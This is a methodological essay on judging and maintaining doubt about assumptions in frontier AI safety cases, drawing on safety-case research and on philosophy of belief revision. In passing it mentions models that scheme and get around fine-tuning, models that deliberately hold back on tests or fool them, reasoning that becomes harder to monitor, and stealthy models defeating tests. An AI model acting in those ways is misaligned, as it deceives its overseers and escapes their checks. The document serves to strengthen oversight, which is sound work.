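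A shared cause of failure does more obvious harm when one safeguard is meant to back up another. Two independent safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01 will both fail with probability 0.0001. If a shared cause accounts for 0.002 of each safeguard's 0.01, the probability that both fail is about 0.002, which is roughly twenty times as high.

The estimates can also share a cause of error. Suppose one team estimated all ten doubts at 0.0001, and there is a 1% chance that its method made every estimate a hundred times too small. Allowing for that chance, the average doubt about each assumption is about 0.0002, and the total is about twice the allowance. Adding the doubts protects against any dependence among the assumptions, but it doesn't correct errors in the estimates themselves.

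### A cyber safety case with seven components

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to calculate a total for part of the UK AI Security Institute's template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The template's top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One branch of the argument is that the system wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks, and the other is that it poses no risk of novel ones. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second branch relies on monitoring after release.

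Barrett and colleagues expanded that branch with invented details. They used three subclaims to support the claim that the developer would detect a novel type of attack and take the system offline within seven days: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the system goes offline within another day. Each subclaim depends on some evidence and on a side condition, for example that a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown was realistic. A further side condition, that the three activities follow one another without delay, brings the total to seven components.

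To estimate such probabilities, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. They weighted the final estimate toward the instances whose answers had varied least between rounds.

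They checked the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had been resolved after the model's training data ended. On these questions, the virtual panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The panel's answers tended to be wrong when its members disagreed widely, though this result narrowly missed the usual level of statistical significance.

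Barrett and colleagues then applied the procedure to eight defeaters in the template instead of the seven components. The panel put seven of them at between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. It put the eighth, that a model schemes and gets around fine-tuning, at only 19%. Barrett and colleagues expect more work on the case to deal with most of the defeaters.

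Ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar answers, with standard deviations of four to seven points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency in the procedure's favour, but a procedure can be consistently wrong. All 50 experts were copies of one model and shared any blind spots it had, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people would be. A stronger model might forecast better, but its copies would still share its mistakes.

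For the seven components, Barrett and colleagues simply assumed values between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives a credence of about 0.17 in the seven-day claim. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the other rule guarantees nothing at all. They then asked how high the seven credences would have to be for an overall credence of 95%. If all are equal, multiplication requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927,

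and adding the doubts requires 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929. Each component therefore needs about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this for judgments about future events, and the complete safety case has many more components. They also remark that 95% may be far too low for a serious harm. With a total allowance of 0.001, each of the seven could have a doubt of only about 0.00014.

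The paper says that both rules assume independence, but only multiplication does. It is right, however, that under both rules every extra claim with any doubt lowers the total. A thorough safety case therefore scores worse than a careless one that has the same doubts but leaves its assumptions out.

### How the parts of the argument fit together

Bloomfield and Rushby, whose earlier work supplied both rules, stopped recommending them for general use in December 2025. The rules give very low figures for the top claim of almost any large argument and take almost no account of how the argument works. A logical check requires every subclaim to be true, but authors may include subclaims for different reasons. In the new method, assessors ask which concerns about the parent claim each subclaim removes, and how much those concerns overlap.

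The table applies the new method and the old rules to Bloomfield and Rushby's example of three subclaims with credences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Credence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: they address the same concerns by independent routes | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate share of the concerns, here 50%, 30% and 20% | Take the weighted average | 0.865 |
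| Contained: one covers everything the others cover | Take the highest credence | 0.90 |
| Cumulative: each builds on those before it | Multiply, using 0.89 and 0.95 for the later two, given the earlier ones | 0.761 |
| Old product rule | Multiply the credences | 0.612 |
| Old sum of doubts | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 0.55 |

Testing and automatic analysis of the program text are diverse ways to show that software contains no unreachable code. If they leave doubts of 5% and 10%, the combined doubt is 0.5%. The three subclaims in Barrett and colleagues' example are cumulative, because staff can't respond to an attack that nobody has detected. Bloomfield and Rushby recalculate the example and find that plain multiplication was correct, since the later subclaims already take the earlier ones as given. For more complex relationships, they recommend a Bayesian network, which is a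 diagram of which statements affect which, with software to calculate the probabilities.

The doubt left by several assumptions together depends heavily on how they are related. If two tests for whether a model is holding back each leave a doubt of 0.05, together they leave 0.0025 if they fail independently, but still 0.05 if the same models fool both. Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors who can't tell whether subclaims are correlated to try the alternative calculations and investigate further if the results differ much.

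The weighted average works if exactly one of several situations will arise and each subclaim covers one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest it for the components of a larger system, which seems wrong when the system needs them all. If a system needs ten independent components and the credence that each is sound is 0.9, the chance that all ten are sound is only 35%, although the average is 90%.

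Assessors or subject experts estimate and record a probability for each assumption, which enters the calculation at the bottom of the argument. If the assumption is a side condition, its probability multiplies the credence produced by the subclaims. In the example of unreachable code, the two kinds of evidence gave a credence of 99.5%. If the assessors are only 90% sure that the evidence is adequate and independent, the credence falls to 89.5%, which removes most of the benefit of having two kinds. The effort, realism and custody assumptions in the grid example are all side conditions, so the new method changes little for them, and adding their doubts still gives a sound upper limit on the total doubt.

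In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, one of the subclaims is an assumption. Engineers test a program against a "test oracle", which decides whether each result is correct, and they assume with 92% credence that the oracle is right. Averaging this with credences of 97% and 99% for two other subclaims gives 96% for the program. But a faulty oracle would also undermine the test results, so the average is too high. A Bayesian network with invented probabilities shows the weakness better. In it, an incorrect program passes the tests 33% of the time. Requiring evidence, before testing begins, that the specification is testable cuts this to 13%.

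### Whether the numbers deserve trust

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve ways of calculating confidence. They knew of little evidence that any of the twelve would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors of these methods usually showed that their method gave a plausible answer in one example, but did not test it in controlled experiments or on historical cases.

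Graydon and Holloway altered those examples until the answers became absurd. Some methods still gave a high score to an argument with 19 strong subclaims and one very weak one. Averaging a subclaim at 95% with another at 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the strong one into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. In a third example, they cut confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%.

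Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method begins only after reviewers have found the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters, so reviewers would have rejected the very weak subclaim before any calculation. They add that splitting the evidence into ten pieces would weaken each piece, so credence in each should fall. They treat the completeness of the hazard list as a side condition and multiply the result by the credence in it, so a credence of 0.01% would reduce credence in safety to 0.009%.

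This answers the absurd examples fairly well, but not the complaint about evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also illustrate their method with made-up numbers, and nobody has shown that safety cases with higher scores have fewer accidents. Their defence depends on reviewers noticing the weak subclaim. A subclaim rated 0.01% would stand out, but one rated 99% that should be rated 90% could easily go unnoticed. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and only one had a positive opinion.

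Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend using the numbers to supplement logical review, for example to compare arguments or find weak points. A limit on total doubt would rely on the numbers more heavily than that. As with a single assumption, rough figures are more reliable for showing that a case exceeds the limit than for showing that it stays within it.

### Sharing out an allowance of doubt

A team can use the sum of doubts as a budget. The steps below show how, using the ten assumptions with a doubt of 0.0001 each and the total allowance of 0.001.

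1. **Set the total from the decision.** The team calculates how much doubt the release can tolerate before it looks at the assumptions, so that nobody adjusts the limit to fit the list.
2. **Hold some back.** Part of the allowance has to cover assumptions that nobody noticed, flaws in the argument, and doubt about the test results and forecasts. The team might reserve 0.0003. No formula gives the right amount, but the number of unlisted assumptions that outside reviewers found in earlier cases is a useful guide.
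3. **Count shared causes once.** If four of the ten assumptions depend on the same log files and would hardly fail for any other reason, they need 0.0001 between them instead of 0.0004. The ten then take up 0.0007, which just fits beside the reserve. The team also has to check whether their joint failure would cause a larger loss.
4. **Adjust for the loss.** An assumption whose failure would cost 100 instead of 1,000 can have ten times the doubt and use the same share of the allowance.
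5. **Give more room to what is hard to check.** Equal shares waste effort. A second engineer might cut the doubt about which files the developer released from 0.0001 to 0.00002 in an afternoon, which frees 0.00008 for the custody assumption. Barrett and colleagues rank doubts by how likely they are to prove justified and how much resolving them would raise credence in the top claim, relative to the effort. For a budget, the doubt removed per hour of work is a simpler guide.
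6. **Run the cheap checks anyway**, even if the total is within the budget.
7. **Leave out what doesn't fit.** The doubt about the effort assumption, which never fell below 0.016 in the previous section's example, is at least sixteen times the whole allowance, and no saving elsewhere can make room for it. The team has to keep that doubt in the calculation or change the release.

Someone has to keep a running total of the doubt across all the assumptions, because engineers who add them one at a time will each see a doubt of 0.0001 and reasonably consider it negligible.

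## When a settled assumption must be reopened

People who treat an assumption as certain still need a way to change their minds. The standard rule for learning from evidence doesn't give them one if "certain" means a probability of 1. Under this rule, known as Bayesian updating, someone who learns evidence E replaces the probability of an assumption A with

P(A given E) = P(A and E)/P(E).

If P(A) is 1, the probability that E happens while A is false is zero. P(A and E) therefore equals P(E), so the new probability of A, P(A and E)/P(E), is still 1. This holds for any E that had some chance of occurring. If A ruled E out, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

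Suppose a developer assumes that it released the same file it tested, then finds a log entry showing different fingerprints for the two files. The probability of such an entry is 0.99 if the files differ. If they are the same, only a logging error could produce it, and the probability of that is 0.000001. A reviewer who initially put the probability that the files differ at 0.0001 would now put it at about 0.99. If she had instead been certain that they were the same, she would have to conclude that the log is wrong, and a thousand more entries like it wouldn't change her mind.

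The second reviewer also can't use her probabilities to judge whether someone loaded an old version by mistake or tampered with the new one, because she assigned zero to every situation in which the files differ.

She could have avoided this by keeping a record of her earlier credence and updating it when evidence arrived, or by following a separate rule for withdrawing assumptions. Philosophers who have written about giving up certainties mostly look for such a rule.

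### Kyburg: counting the excuses

Kyburg (1991) argues in *Giving up Certainties* that an assumption must be given up when keeping it would mean accepting too many improbable things. If he thinks all swans are white and one student reports a black one, he assumes the student made a mistake. When many people report black swans, he gives up the generalisation, because it is too improbable that they are all mistaken. The change is sudden. Until then, he accepts the generalisation and rejects every report, since even one true report would contradict it.

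A reviewer can apply this by counting how often a team explains away evidence against an assumption. Suppose a team assumes that its software records every command the model issues. The staff find gaps in the records and blame failed uploads, which affect about one run in 1,000, so they should expect two gaps in 2,000 runs. If they find ten, the chance of at least that many from failed uploads alone is about 1 in 20,000, so failed uploads are not a reasonable explanation for all ten gaps, even though they were for each gap on its own.

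Improbable observations alone don't justify reopening an assumption, because improbable things happen all the time. Kyburg adds that the observations support an alternative if it makes them more probable than the assumption does. Here the alternative is that the software misses some kinds of command.

The team could still keep its assumption by concluding that uploads fail more often than it thought, but that would make every other conclusion it drew from the uploaded records less reliable. Kyburg proposes comparing what people could predict with and without the assumption, weighting each prediction by its reliability. For example, people keep the assumption that lengths add up exactly, although almost no measurements agree with it perfectly, because the measurement errors they have to accept are small and the assumption lets them predict a great deal.

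Kyburg leaves open how to choose the relevant predictions and how much each kind of error matters. These choices are important in a safety case because an assumption can yield hundreds of correct predictions about ordinary use and fail in the one situation where an error would be disastrous. A reviewer should therefore weight errors by the harm they could do.

### Levi: certain but open to correction

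Isaac Levi started out as a fallibilist, but by 1971 he had concluded that people can be certain of a belief now and still be open to correcting it later (Olsson, 2006, *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*). In his terms, a full belief leaves no serious possibility of error from the believer's present point of view.

Levi's principle for changing beliefs is "where it doesn't itch don't scratch". He follows the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that real doubt needs a positive reason, usually a surprising experience. The mere possibility that a belief is false isn't enough. A reviewer who follows this rule will reopen the custody assumption if an access log shows a download that nobody can explain, but not just because somebody asks, "What if the weights were stolen?"

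One of Levi's examples, which Olsson retells, shows the danger of ending checks on a settled assumption. Before the invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush and his advisers presumably considered it settled that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. They therefore saw no point in letting the weapons inspectors continue. On Levi's view they didn't have to justify the belief to themselves, though they arguably had to justify it to the public and the United Nations. But the inspections might have given them the reason for doubt that they lacked. People who write a safety case may stop recalculating the probability of an assumption they have settled, but they shouldn't shut down the checks that could show it to be false.

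In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, Levi (1999) describes a person's outlook as having two parts, her full beliefs and a commitment about which probabilities to use with each set of full beliefs she might come to hold. If she gives up a belief, this commitment determines which probabilities she uses next. A team could write down in advance, "If we withdraw the custody assumption, we will put the yearly probability of theft at 2% until we know more." Such commitments can also be revised for good reason.

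A harder problem arises when an observation contradicts a settled assumption. Suppose a team has assumed that its model's weights never left its servers, and an outside researcher then produces a copy. If the team accepts both the assumption and the evidence, its beliefs are inconsistent. Olsson objected that people in this position can't use their beliefs to decide which one to drop, because an inconsistent set of beliefs no longer separates what is possible from what isn't.

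Levi (2003), in *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine*, concedes that people whose beliefs have become contradictory can't withdraw an assumption by deliberate decision, but answers that they can follow a routine they designed while their beliefs were still consistent. Kyburg describes a simple procedure based on Levi's earlier work, in which people drop both of the conflicting statements and then add back the one that the rest of their knowledge supports. A team should therefore write the rule for withdrawing an assumption at the time it settles that assumption. A team that waits for the contradiction will choose the rule under pressure and will probably prefer one that keeps the release on schedule.

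Levi's account fits less well when the stakes rise but the evidence stays the same. He wanted people to use a single standard of serious possibility for both research and practical decisions. A reviewer who followed him strictly would seem to have no reason to reopen an assumption just because the developer plans a more dangerous use of the model. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objects that the practical stakes can affect whether a person knows something.

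### Hansson: remembering what was ruled out

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at KTH in Stockholm, points out in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision* (2023) that people add and drop full beliefs all the time, but under standard Bayesian revision they could never drop one. His mathematical solution uses infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. *Revising Probabilities and Full Beliefs* (KTH, 2020) describes them as a way to keep track of possibilities that people don't take seriously now but may have to consider later.

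In the example of the two files, the team would give the assumption a probability of 1 − δ, where δ is infinitesimal, so the assumption is certain for everyday purposes. It would then divide δ among the ways the assumption could be false, say half for an old version loaded by mistake and half for tampering. If the team later learns that the files differ, the probability of tampering becomes (δ/2)/δ, or one half, and the team can immediately investigate both explanations.

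An infinitesimal doubt remains infinitesimal even when multiplied by a hundred or a billion. A series of mildly suspicious logs would therefore never raise it to 0.001, and the model contains no threshold at which the team has to act. An ordinary number such as 0.0001 works better for a reviewer, but she can still borrow the idea of listing the ways the assumption could fail, with rough weights, when she settles it.

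### Evidence against the assumption or its support

Six kinds of change should make a team reopen an assumption, and only two of them involve evidence that casts doubt on it. The most obvious is evidence that the assumption is false. To find out whether such evidence is strong enough, the team can use Bayes' rule in the form

new odds of falsity = old odds of falsity × P(E given not A)/P(E given A).

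Suppose a developer assumes that its limit on the number of copies each customer can run is working. The team puts the probability that the limit is broken at 0.00001, and the threshold for reopening the assumption in this decision is 0.001. A billing record then shows more use than the permitted copies could produce. Clock errors cause such a record in one month out of 1,000 when the limit works, while such records appear in one month out of ten when it is broken. The record is therefore 100 times likelier if the limit is broken, which raises that probability to about 0.001. The team must reopen the assumption, even though the limit is still about 99.9% likely to be working.

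When the threshold for reopening an assumption and the doubt about it are both small, dividing the threshold by the doubt gives roughly how many times likelier the evidence must be if the assumption is false than if it is true. For example, if an easy check is available, the threshold is 0.00005 and the doubt is 0.00001, evidence only five times likelier if the assumption is false is enough to reopen it.

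Evidence against an assumption can build up gradually. Seven independent pieces, each twice as likely if the assumption is false as if it is true, multiply the odds that it is false by 128. If a different employee sees each piece and rightly considers it minor, nobody will notice that the total has passed the limit.

A team should also reopen an assumption when it learns that the evidence for the assumption was faulty, even if nothing suggests that the assumption is false. Kyburg, for example, believes that between 50% and 52% of births are male because he learned this from sources he trusts. He wouldn't change this belief if his daughter had a boy, but he would have to change it a good deal if he found out that the sources were unreliable.

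In the example of the two files, suppose the doubt was 0.01 before an engineer compared the fingerprints and 0.0001 afterwards. She then learns that her comparison program may report a match when one of the files is missing. If it did so here, the comparison was worthless and the doubt is 0.01 again. Even if she thinks there is only a 10% chance of this, the doubt is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011,

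which is above a limit of 0.001. She can do this calculation only if someone recorded what the doubt was before the comparison. She should also find out which other assumptions relied on the same program.

### A new decision or a new option

Higher stakes can make a team reopen an assumption without any new evidence. In *Full Belief*, Kyburg imagines that he fully believes his car will start, for stakes up to 99 to 1. If he stands to gain $1 and lose $50, he will count on the car starting. If he could lose $200 for the same gain, he has to go back to the probability that it will start, although he has learned nothing new about the car.

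The threshold formula gives the same result for an AI system. Suppose a developer approved a model for answering customers' questions, with a gain b of 1 and a loss L of 1,000, and now wants to use it to write control software for power stations. If b is still 1 but L is 100,000, the threshold falls from about 0.001 to 1/100,001, which is just under 0.00001. A doubt of 0.00001 was about a hundred times smaller than the old threshold but is slightly above the new one, so the developer must reopen the assumption before approving the new use.

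Only the ratio of possible loss to gain matters, so growth in the number of customers isn't a reason to reopen the assumption if both rise in proportion. The concern is a use that adds much more to the possible loss than to the gain. Customers often discover such uses themselves, so the stakes may rise without anyone deciding to raise them.

A new option can also lower the threshold. Suppose a developer assumes, with a doubt of 0.0001, that none of the questions in its safety tests appeared in the model's training data. When it settled this assumption, searching the data by hand would have cost more than the release was worth. The only alternative to relying on the assumption was to hold the model back, and the threshold was about 0.001. A new program can now search the data in an afternoon at a cost of 0.05. With L at 1,000, the threshold for skipping the search falls to 0.00005, half the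 existing doubt.

In such cases, the developer can easily reopen the assumption by running the search, but noticing that this is possible is harder. The model has not changed, so nothing will prompt a review, and someone has to check periodically whether an old assumption has become easy to test.

### A changed system or a longer list

Evidence about one version of a system may not apply to the next. Suppose a developer has used tests on an older model to settle the assumption that staff who monitor the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task, would notice a plan for an attack. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less reliable to monitor. The developer therefore can't just copy the assumption into the safety case for a new model, even if the old test results are correct.

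Developers change their models and the surrounding software constantly and can't reopen every assumption after each change, but they can estimate how much doubt a change adds. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of affecting how the model writes out its reasoning, and the doubt about the monitoring assumption would be 0.2 if it did. The update then adds about 0.002 to the doubt, twice a limit of 0.001. Correcting a spelling mistake in the user manual adds practically no doubt.

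The setting can change while the model stays the same. An assumption that customers can't connect the model to their own databases may stop being true when another company sells a tool for doing so. Those maintaining the safety case can sometimes keep a narrower assumption, for example that customers on one restricted plan can't make the connection, but they then have to find every place where the argument relied on the broader one.

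Finally, a team may have to reopen an assumption because it has added others. Suppose the team allows a total doubt of 0.001. Its doubts about the existing assumptions add up to 0.0007, and it reserves the other 0.0003 for what it may have overlooked. It then starts to store backups of the weights with another company, and assumes that this company encrypts them. If the doubt about encryption is 0.0002, the total rises to 0.0009 and only 0.0001 of the reserve is left. None of the old assumptions has become less probable, but the combined doubt is now too large to leave the reserve the team set aside.

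The team can reopen whichever assumption is easiest to check, even if it isn't the newest. If the team can encrypt the backups itself before sending them, it may not need the new assumption.

### Reasons not to reopen too readily

Rechecking an assumption takes time that reviewers could spend on something else. Suppose a safety case has 50 settled assumptions and a full review of each takes one person two weeks. Reviewing all of them every month would take 1,200 working weeks a year, or about 25 full-time staff. Most of this work would repeat the same tests and miss the same problems, so it would reduce the doubt very little. Reopening one assumption may also unsettle others that rely on it, and engineers can't build much on premises that keep changing.

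Israel (1994), in *Commentary on Kyburg*, considers this stability part of what beliefs are for. Beliefs let people ignore many of the small occasions for changing their minds and keep their thinking and plans fairly steady. Israel compares this with Michael Bratman's argument about intentions. Someone who has decided to take the train doesn't reconsider at every bus stop on the way to the station.

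The argument for keeping assumptions stable is strongest when many people use them, since all of those people would have to stop and rethink. But it only justifies ignoring small doubts, not evidence that pushes doubt past the threshold. Stability also benefits the developer in a way it doesn't benefit the public, because a company that wants to keep selling a model will always find it inconvenient to reopen an assumption, whether or not there is good reason to.

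A margin protects against needless reopening better than a general reluctance does. If doubt about an assumption is only just below the limit when the team settles it, slightly bad news will push it over, and good news a week later will bring it back. The team could instead settle an assumption only when the doubt is at most a tenth of the limit. Evidence would then force a review only if it were about ten times more likely if the assumption is false than if it is true. If the assumption is true, the chance that the evidence ever reaches that level is at most one in ten, however long it keeps arriving. If the doubt starts at a hundredth of the limit, the chance is at most one in 100. These figures hold only if the team correctly estimates how likely the evidence is in each case.

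Jane Friedman, a philosopher who works on the norms of inquiry, argues that believing an answer settles the question for the believer, so there is something wrong with believing it while still inquiring into it. On this view, if a reviewer who believed the network settings were correct orders another check to find out whether they are, she has either given up her belief for the time being or is doing something improper.

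This explains why it seems odd for a person who remembers locking the door to go back five times to look. She treats a question as open when she has every reason to consider it closed. But Brown's surgeon, described earlier, is a problem for this view, because he knows which kidney to remove and should still double-check before operating. It seems wrong to tell him that he must stop believing what he knows before he checks, or that checking is a mistake.

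Part of the disagreement is about whether double-checking is inquiry. Perhaps the surgeon is guarding against the small chance that he has the wrong kidney, rather than trying to find out which one to remove. People writing a safety case don't need to decide this. They can keep using a settled assumption while a routine test runs. If every scheduled test counted as reopening, no assumption could stay settled while it was being monitored. They reopen the assumption when the test result, or one of the other changes described above, makes the doubt too large for the decision.

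Friedman's view is still useful as a warning about repeated checks. Someone who orders a check should be able to say what result would change her decision. If no result would change it, or if the check would miss the same errors as the last one, she has no reason to run it.

### What may continue during a review

A team that reopens an assumption stops relying on it and suspends judgment about whether it is true. The team should explain this to everyone who uses the safety case. Otherwise some of them will keep relying on the assumption, and others will conclude that the system has failed.

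The review has to start from premises that don't include the assumption. Kyburg asks what could be a better reason for a statement than the statement itself, which is why people find it hard to give up something they have accepted as evidence. Reviewers can't establish that the logs are complete by finding no gaps in them. When a developer and a regulator disagree, Levi advises that both may retreat to the beliefs they share and investigate from there. Olsson quotes him as adding that they won't want to give up more than they need to reach agreement, since they lose information with each belief they drop. For example, a dispute about whether the model was trying in its tests gives them no reason to question the electricity supply.

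Some decisions can continue as before, because an assumption that is now too doubtful for a release may still be certain enough for choosing a diagram. For decisions that the doubt does affect, the team should again include the assumption's current probability in the calculation. It should postpone steps that it can't reverse, such as giving customers a copy of the weights.

If the model is already in use, the team must also decide whether to withdraw it during the review. Suppose the yearly gain is 1, the yearly loss if the assumption is false is 1,000, and both build up evenly over time. Continuing use during a one-week review exposes people to only 1/52 of the loss, but a pause would also give up only 1/52 of the gain. The threshold for continuing is therefore still a probability of about 0.001 that the assumption is false, however short the review.

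Two things can change this result:

- Withdrawing the model may have a cost of its own, for example because hospitals that depend on it have to switch to another system. With a doubt of 0.002, continuing for the week loses about 0.019 on average compared with a pause, so the team should continue if the switch would cost more than that. With a doubt of 0.02, continuing loses about 0.37, and only a very costly switch would justify it.
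- The loss may not build up evenly. If an attacker who had found the flaw would use it at once, the whole loss of 1,000 could fall within the week, while a pause would still give up only a week's gain. The threshold for continuing then drops to about 0.00002.

The team can limit the model's use without stopping it entirely. It can restrict the model to customers it knows well, turn off the feature that depends on the assumption, or require human approval before the model acts. Like any measure meant to reduce the loss, these help only if they would work even if the assumption were false. For example, human approval gives little protection if the assumption in doubt is that people can tell when the model's actions are harmful.

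The review should have a deadline, and the team should decide beforehand what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If the assumption becomes settled again by default, anyone who wants to keep it can do so by delaying the review.

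## Recording and monitoring a settled assumption, with a worked AI case

Several of the calculations above need numbers from the past. A reviewer who learns that a test was faulty has to know how large the doubt was before the test, and an engineer who wants to reuse an assumption has to know which decision the team settled it for. The team should write these things down on the day it settles the assumption, because people forget them within months or leave the company.

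### What to write down

One page per assumption is usually enough, with seven entries:

- The exact wording. "The weights are secure" could mean that nobody has copied them, that nobody could, or that the company follows its security policy, and evidence for one of these may say little about the others. The wording should give the version of the system, the setting and the dates, so that two readers would agree on what would make it false.
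- The decision it serves, including the gain, the loss and the cost of any available check. Without these figures, a later user can't tell whether her own decision needs a lower doubt.
- The bound on the doubt and the evidence for it. The team should note how large the doubt was before each piece of evidence, and list the ways the assumption could be false with a rough weight for each.
- The claims that depend on it. If the team withdraws the assumption, it has to find every conclusion that relied on it, including other settled assumptions.
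- The period for which it is valid. An end date makes somebody look again even if nothing has happened in the meantime.
- The conditions for reopening it. These turn the six kinds of change described above into events that a person can recognise, such as "the search of the training data now costs less than $50,000". The team should also write down which probability it will use while a review is under way.
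- The person responsible. She watches the dates and conditions and has the authority to withdraw the assumption, so her bonus shouldn't depend on the product launch.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, ask developers for much of the same information about a whole safety case. They want to see the decision it supports, the version of the system, the conditions it relies on, the evidence that would overturn it and the changes that would invalidate it. They seem to disagree about naming a responsible person, because they recommend that the organisation, not named employees, should be the author of a safety case for a release. They argue that the organisation takes the responsibility and that people find criticism of their own work uncomfortable. But a company can answer for the release and still put one person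 in charge of each assumption, so that someone notices when an entry expires.

### Indicators and dynamic safety cases

Fifty assumptions are too many to monitor by reading logs. In UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, a safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. A measurement on the wrong side of the threshold counts as a violation of that claim. For the assumption that the software records every command the model issues, the indicator could be the number of gaps in the log per 1,000 runs, with a threshold of four. The software's average speed would not be a safety performance indicator, because no claim in the safety case depends on it.

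*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains the standard's distinction between lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, such as accidents or times when a human driver had to step in. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting the objects the software was unsure about. A developer of frontier AI has to rely mostly on leading indicators, because the first accident may be the one the safety case is meant to rule out.

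Some indicators produce readings continuously. Others need a new reading only after an event, such as a major software release, or at long intervals, such as when staff judge whether the test data still resemble real use. A reading becomes less informative as it ages, so Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty as time passes without a new one.

A dynamic safety case is one that its authors keep revising with such readings. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015. In a later version by Denney and Pai, counts from daily operation update the probabilities in the argument, which in turn update the estimated risk of the whole system.

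Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why safety cases for AI need continual updates. Developers discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. Many companies also build products on a language model that another firm maintains and may change without notice, so they can't freeze the system they assessed. Lee and colleagues propose software that links claims to live measurements, checks each revised case and stores it in a registry where oversight bodies can trace the changes. Deciding how often to revise a case is harder, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues still listed when and how to update one after release as a problem that needed research.

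Engineers can keep using a settled assumption while the monitoring software recalculates the doubt every hour. The software has to alert them only when the doubt exceeds the recorded limit.

### Updating confidence while a system runs

Herd and Heinemann, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, tried one way of doing the arithmetic on a simulated driver-assistance function that detects roadworks. They monitored the claim that one component, which finds traffic cones in camera images, performs well enough. In tests before the simulated drives, the component had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%.

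They express confidence in subjective logic, which divides a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Uncertainty is the part that the evidence hasn't yet assigned to either side. After r favourable and s unfavourable observations,

belief = r/(r + s + 2),

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2),

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

For the cone detector, this gives a belief of about 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then raised the uncertainty by hand to account for doubts about the quality of the test images. That was sensible, because the formula reflects the number of cones but not whether the images resemble real roads.

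During the drives, a monitor examined camera frames in groups of ten. A frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. After each group, the software updated the claim by adding the new evidence to the old and then moving part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the violations. Confidence therefore rises slowly while there are no violations and drops at once when there is one.

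In one drive, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered. It ended lower than it started, but with less uncertainty because there was more evidence. Belief rose on a stretch without violations. A short drive at night produced too little evidence to reduce the uncertainty much.

Ordinary Bayesian updating would only add the counts. Suppose a claim has 79 favourable and 19 unfavourable observations behind it. Its expected success rate is (79 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.80. Nine clean frames and one violation then raise the rate to 89/110, about 0.81, because nine out of ten is better than the record so far. Herd and Heinemann want violations to lower confidence, because any violation may mean that the claim no longer holds. If their second step moves a twelfth of the belief, which is the disbelief that one violation in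 ten frames produces, the rate falls to about 0.74.

The result partly reflects a decision to react quickly, so it is no longer a probability in the usual sense, and a team can't compare it with a limit such as 0.0005 or enter it in a budget of doubt. It is better to treat it as an alarm that starts a review, where the team uses Bayes' rule to find out how large the doubt is.

Herd and Heinemann also assume that each group of frames is independent of the others. But successive frames show almost the same scene, so a hundred clean frames may provide little more evidence than ten, and the calculated uncertainty shrinks too fast. Herd and Heinemann intend to work on this, and concede that the thresholds may need much tuning before anyone can use the method in practice.

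They suggest that an alarm could go off only if confidence stays low for some time, so that operators don't keep switching back and forth. That may suit a cone detector if the car can slow down in the meantime. It would be a bad rule for the custody assumption, because a team shouldn't wait for a second unexplained download of its model's weights.

### When nothing shows that an assumption is false

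The monitor could count missed cones because the simulator contained the position of every cone. A car on a real road has no such list. If its detector misses a cone, the car's records show an empty lane, and the operators have to find the mistake another way, such as by having staff check a sample of the recordings.

Some false assumptions about AI systems produce even less evidence that they are false. A thief who bypasses the access log leaves no trace in it, and as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out, a logging system can't detect gaps in its own logs. They add that a test for stealth stops working once a model is stealthy enough to defeat it, and nobody may notice.

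How much a quiet period is worth depends on the probability q that the indicator would have shown a violation by now if the assumption were false. If the indicator never gives false alarms, a quiet period changes the odds as follows:

new odds of falsity = old odds of falsity × (1 − q).

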